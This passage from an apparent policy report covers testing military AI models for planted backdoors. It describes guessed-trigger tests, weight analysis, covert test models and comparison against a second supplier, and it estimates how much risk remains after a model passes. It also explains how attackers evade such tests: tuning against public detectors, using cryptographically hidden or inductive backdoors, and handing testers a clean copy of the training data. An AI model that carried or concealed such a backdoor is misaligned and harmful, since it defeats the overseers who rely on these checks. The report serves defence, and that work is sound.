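| Likely triggers | Add markings an enemy could use to images of tanks | A backdoor with a guessable trigger | Misses a trigger that nobody thought of |
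| Inside tests | Run trigger inversion and weight analysis | Some triggers that nobody guessed | False alarms, and weaker results on large models |
| Second supplier | Compare answers with an independently made model | Errors that only one model makes | Works only if the trigger appears in the images |

The reference model is trained by the same procedure on trusted data, so it shows how much of the change comes from ordinary fine-tuning. If the delivered model has changed in a way the reference model hasn't, the testers should ask the contractor why.

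The testers should ask people who know the enemy and the mission which triggers are likely. Twenty shapes in ten colours make 200 markings. Testing each on 50 images of tanks takes 10,000 runs, which a small image model can finish in minutes. If the model normally misses two tanks in 50 but misses 40 when they carry an orange square, the problem is clear without a statistical test. The list of triggers for the analysis model might include unit names, place names, dates after the expected deployment and the headings that appear on real reports. The contractor should not see the list, because an insider could then choose a trigger that isn't on it.

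Tests that examine the inside of the model need its weights, so the contract has to give the testers access to them. A developer that lets the government use its model only through a cloud service may refuse. If the contractor trained the model in an accredited facility, the weights are already there, and the testers can work without making another copy.

Weight analysis also needs models for comparison. Training 200 versions of the drone model for an hour each, half with planted backdoors, would cost about $1,000 in computing at the H100 price used earlier. Training 200 analysis models would cost roughly $35,000 to $80,000, and weight analysis would probably work less well on them because they are much larger.

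The office can also slip a few of those planted models in among the real deliveries without telling the testers. The share they find gives the office a rough idea of how good they are at finding that kind of backdoor. If they find only two out of ten, a clean report on the real model is weak evidence that the model has no such backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison advanced models, which would supply harder test cases than the office could make itself.

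A model from a second supplier is useful because an attacker would have to compromise both models to make them fail together. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers so that staff can use each model to check the others' work. The White House memorandum directs agencies to speed up bringing in models from several vendors, which should make a second model easier to find.

The two models must be independent. If two contractors start from the same open base model or buy labels from the same firm, both models could have the same backdoor. Using different base models is not enough if both are trained on the same data, since Phantom Transfer worked across unrelated models.

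The office also has to decide what happens when the models disagree. If the drone holds its fire whenever they do, an attacker can stop it from firing by corrupting only one of them. During acceptance testing, a person can examine every disagreement and look for something the images have in common. At a 5 per cent disagreement rate, 100,000 frames would produce 5,000 disagreements, which would take about 14 hours to review at ten seconds each.

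Even a model that passes all four tests needs monitoring in use.

### Whether testing is enough

The case for relying on tests is that they examine the model the military will use. A test doesn't depend on anyone's honesty except the testers'. A start-up with a good model but no secure building also faces the same test as a large contractor. Anthropic pointed to the government's tests in its dispute with the Pentagon.

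How much a passed test reduces the risk of a backdoor depends on how many backdoors the test misses. Suppose one delivered model in 100 has a backdoor, and the tests catch 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, the tests would flag nine bad ones and 99 good ones. The risk in a model that passed would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the tests caught only half the backdoors, the risk would fall to just under 0.6 per cent. Nobody knows how well tests perform against a backdoor made by a capable state, but they probably do worse than in contests where the testers knew how the backdoors had been made.

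Because most detectors are public, a capable attacker can also run them on the backdoored model and keep adjusting it until it passes. Testers usually receive only one delivery and have a deadline to meet. In theory, an attacker could go further and use cryptography to hide the backdoor, and Reese and colleagues consider such backdoors especially hard to detect.

Tests alone are too weak a basis for accepting a model that could get someone killed. But a protected training process can still produce a bad model from bad inputs, so those who say that only such a process gives assurance overstate its value.

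The best reason to require both controlled training and testing is that controlled training leaves testers with far fewer possible triggers to check. An ordinary backdoor's trigger has to appear in the training data. If 5,000 training examples average 200 words, they contain about a million five-word phrases. At 1,000 tests a second, a tester could try them all in 17 minutes, whereas trying phrases at random would take billions of years. Testing each phrase in ten different requests would take less than three hours.

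That search works only if the testers have the data the contractor actually used. A contractor training on its own machines could hand over a clean copy of the data and keep the poisoned one, whereas an accredited system's records tie the finished weights to a particular set of files. The search would still miss anything already hidden in the base model, as well as an inductive backdoor, whose trigger need not appear in the data. To look for those, the testers would have to guess triggers and examine the weights.
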